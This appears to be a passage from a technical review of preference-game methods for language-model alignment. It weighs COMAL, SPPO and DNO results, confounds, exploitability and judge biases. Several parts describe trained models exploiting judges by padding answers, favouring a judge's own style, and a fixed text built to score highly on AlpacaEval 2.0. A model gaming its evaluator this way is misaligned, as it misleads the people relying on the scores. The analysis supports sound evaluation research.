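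The judge in these experiments was meant to imitate raters who disagree. It averages the Bradley-Terry probabilities of two reward models. No single reward can reproduce all of its win rates, but its majority preferences can never form a cycle. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two answers' scores under the two models. The first answer wins more than half the time if

σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The majority preference always follows the sum of the two scores, and the minimax winner gives the answer with the highest sum. The preferences therefore can't form a cycle, so COMAL's lead over the other methods can't come from avoiding one.

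The learning rate, η, may explain part of COMAL's lead on Llama. COMAL lowered η from 500 to 10 after the sixth iteration, while each competing run kept η fixed. Iterated IPO and INPO deteriorated after six iterations at 500, and were stable but weaker at 10. Running a competitor with COMAL's schedule would have been a fairer comparison. On Qwen, every method kept η at 500, and COMAL's lead was smaller.

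Much of the lead also disappears under a different judge. When GPT-4 judged the Llama models, COMAL beat iterated IPO on AlpacaEval (53.5% against 50.6%) but not on Arena-Hard (41.3% against 43.8%). On Qwen, COMAL was slightly behind on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues note that Arena-Hard compares each model with one fixed opponent, whereas COMAL aims to do well against every opponent. That is a fair point, but users who want good answers may care more about whether judges agree.

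These experiments give stronger evidence about the value of fresh samples than about the value of the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with a single round of IPO, using only samples from the starting model. On Llama, iterated IPO made one pass through the same prompts with the same loss and judge, but it drew new samples from the latest policy six times and updated its reference each time. It beat the single-round model in 79.3% of comparisons, a much larger margin than COMAL's over iterated IPO.

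Rosset and colleagues tried something similar with DNO. They pooled all the pairs from three iterations, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them in one pass. The resulting model reached 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for step-by-step training, so it kept about two thirds of the gain. Producing the pairs still took the three iterations. Tsai and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Tang and colleagues that identified sampling from the current policy as the main advantage of online training. The benefit of fresh samples doesn't depend on a game, because a method that maximizes a reward can draw them too.

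Teacher answers can't be the whole explanation, since SPPO and INPO improve without them. Imitating them isn't enough either. When Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on highly rated answers from GPT-4 Turbo, its score rose only from 10.8% to 11.6%. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more.

### How exploitable are the trained models?

Success in the game means low exploitability under the training judge, but benchmarks measure the win rate against one fixed opponent under another judge. A direct test would freeze the final model and train an opponent to beat it. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from equilibrium this way only in their three-option game, where they could compute it.

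Comparisons between trained models give a lower bound on exploitability. Since COMAL beat the INPO model 64.2% of the time on Llama, the INPO model's exploitability under that judge is at least 0.142. None of the other models in the study beat COMAL, but none was trained to, so COMAL's own exploitability remains unknown.

SPPO's final Mistral model was also exploitable, because the final iterated-IPO model beat it according to PairRM, which defined SPPO's game. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long answers, since the IPO model wrote about 2,760 characters per answer and the SPPO model about 2,160. GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge, preferred the SPPO model. That is a good reason to choose SPPO's answers, but SPPO did better on the benchmark while doing worse in the game it was supposed to solve.

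The win rates between trained models show no cycle either. All the Llama pairings that Liu and colleagues report fit a single ranking, with COMAL at the top. The margins don't quite match what one score per model would predict, because COMAL beat the other four main methods but had the lowest win rate of the five against the starting model (90.4%).

### A biased judge has a biased equilibrium

The minimax winner is unbeatable only according to the judge. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a padded version of it 52% of the time, but the judge adds five percentage points to the win rate of the longer answer. The judge then prefers the padded version 53% of the time, so the minimax winner always pads. If each further sentence also gains any advantage, however slight, the solution is the longest answer allowed. A KL penalty can limit the padding, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias.

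When preferences form a cycle, a judge's bias toward one response can increase how often the solution gives a different one. In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. Suppose C is the longest answer and the judge adds ten percentage points to its win rate against each of the others. B now beats C only 60% of the time, and C beats A 80%. The solution changes from 40% A, 40% B and 20% C to 20% A, 60% B and 20% C. C's share stays the same because a policy that gave C more often would lose to B. Under the true preferences, an opponent that always answers A or always answers B beats the new policy 52% of the time.

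Answers got longer in most of these experiments. SPPO lengthened Mistral's answers by 29%, and the large DNO run more than doubled the length of its starting model's answers. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, Llama's answers grew by 69% and Mistral's more than fivefold. About 5% of Llama's answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so some very long answers raised the average. Rosset and colleagues describe the sudden growth in DNO's first iteration as computation wasted on a spurious signal.

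Answer length could also explain the improvement. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, iterated IPO lengthened answers more than SPPO did. DPO's loss can widen the gap between two answers by making outputs longer. Longer answers may also be more informative. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing answers of equal length, but they didn't run the test.

Judges can also favor their own style. In the re-implementation, GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the final comparisons. In each iteration, its answer was the better one in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues of *preference leakage*, a judge's tendency to favor models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model produced the data and judged the results, and 3% to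 9% when they were different models from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so we can't subtract them from DNO's gains, but some of those gains may come from a growing resemblance to GPT-4o.

The runs with open-weight judges don't settle this. Llama's raw win rate against GPT-4o was 47.5% when Llama 70B was the training judge and 48.3% when GPT-4o was, which suggests that self-preference was not decisive. But the length-controlled scores differ by 5 points, and GPT-4o judged the final comparisons in both cases. A final judge from another model family would be a better test.

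A judge can give high scores to bad responses. Zheng and colleagues wrote a text that scores 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when a model returns it for every prompt. If such a judge defined the game, returning this text would be a very strong strategy. Ordinary self-play would be unlikely to discover it because the policy would almost never sample it, but a better search for unbeaten responses might.

The biases don't explain all of the gains. Wu and colleagues trained with PairRM and evaluated with GPT-4 Turbo, and Liu and colleagues trained with two open reward models and evaluated with GPT-4. Both found large gains over the starting models, so the gains were not specific to the training judge. After training, using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers still raised the score of SPPO's Mistral model from 28.5% to 32.1%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that training had not yet over-optimized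 for PairRM.

### The case for pairwise judges

Supporters of preference games argue that the games can help even without cycles, because a judge that reads two answers together can be more accurate than one that scores each separately, and a method that works with win rates can make full use of such a judge. The evidence for greater accuracy is fairly good. In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2024), who trained a reward model and a pairwise model from the same base model and data. The pairwise model did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, with both base models they tried. Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, performs about as well as reward models built on a 13-billion-parameter model.

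A more accurate judge should also give a better equilibrium, because the size of its errors limits how far any opponent can beat the solution under the true preferences. But this supports pairwise judging more than it supports the game. Reading two answers side by side can make an error in one easier to spot, even if all preferences follow a single ranking, and other methods can use a pairwise judge too. When Zhang and colleagues gave iterated DPO the pairwise judge, it gained 5.4 points on Arena-Hard but only 0.2 on AlpacaEval. In the image experiments of *Pref-GRPO*, most of the improvement also came from changing the judge rather than from replacing scores with win rates.

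The game would be needed if an accurate judge's preferences formed cycles among the answers a policy actually gives. Wu and colleagues point out that PairRM's preferences need not be transitive, but that doesn't show how often they form cycles on SPPO's samples. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how DNO handles intransitive preferences, although these are the method's main motivation.
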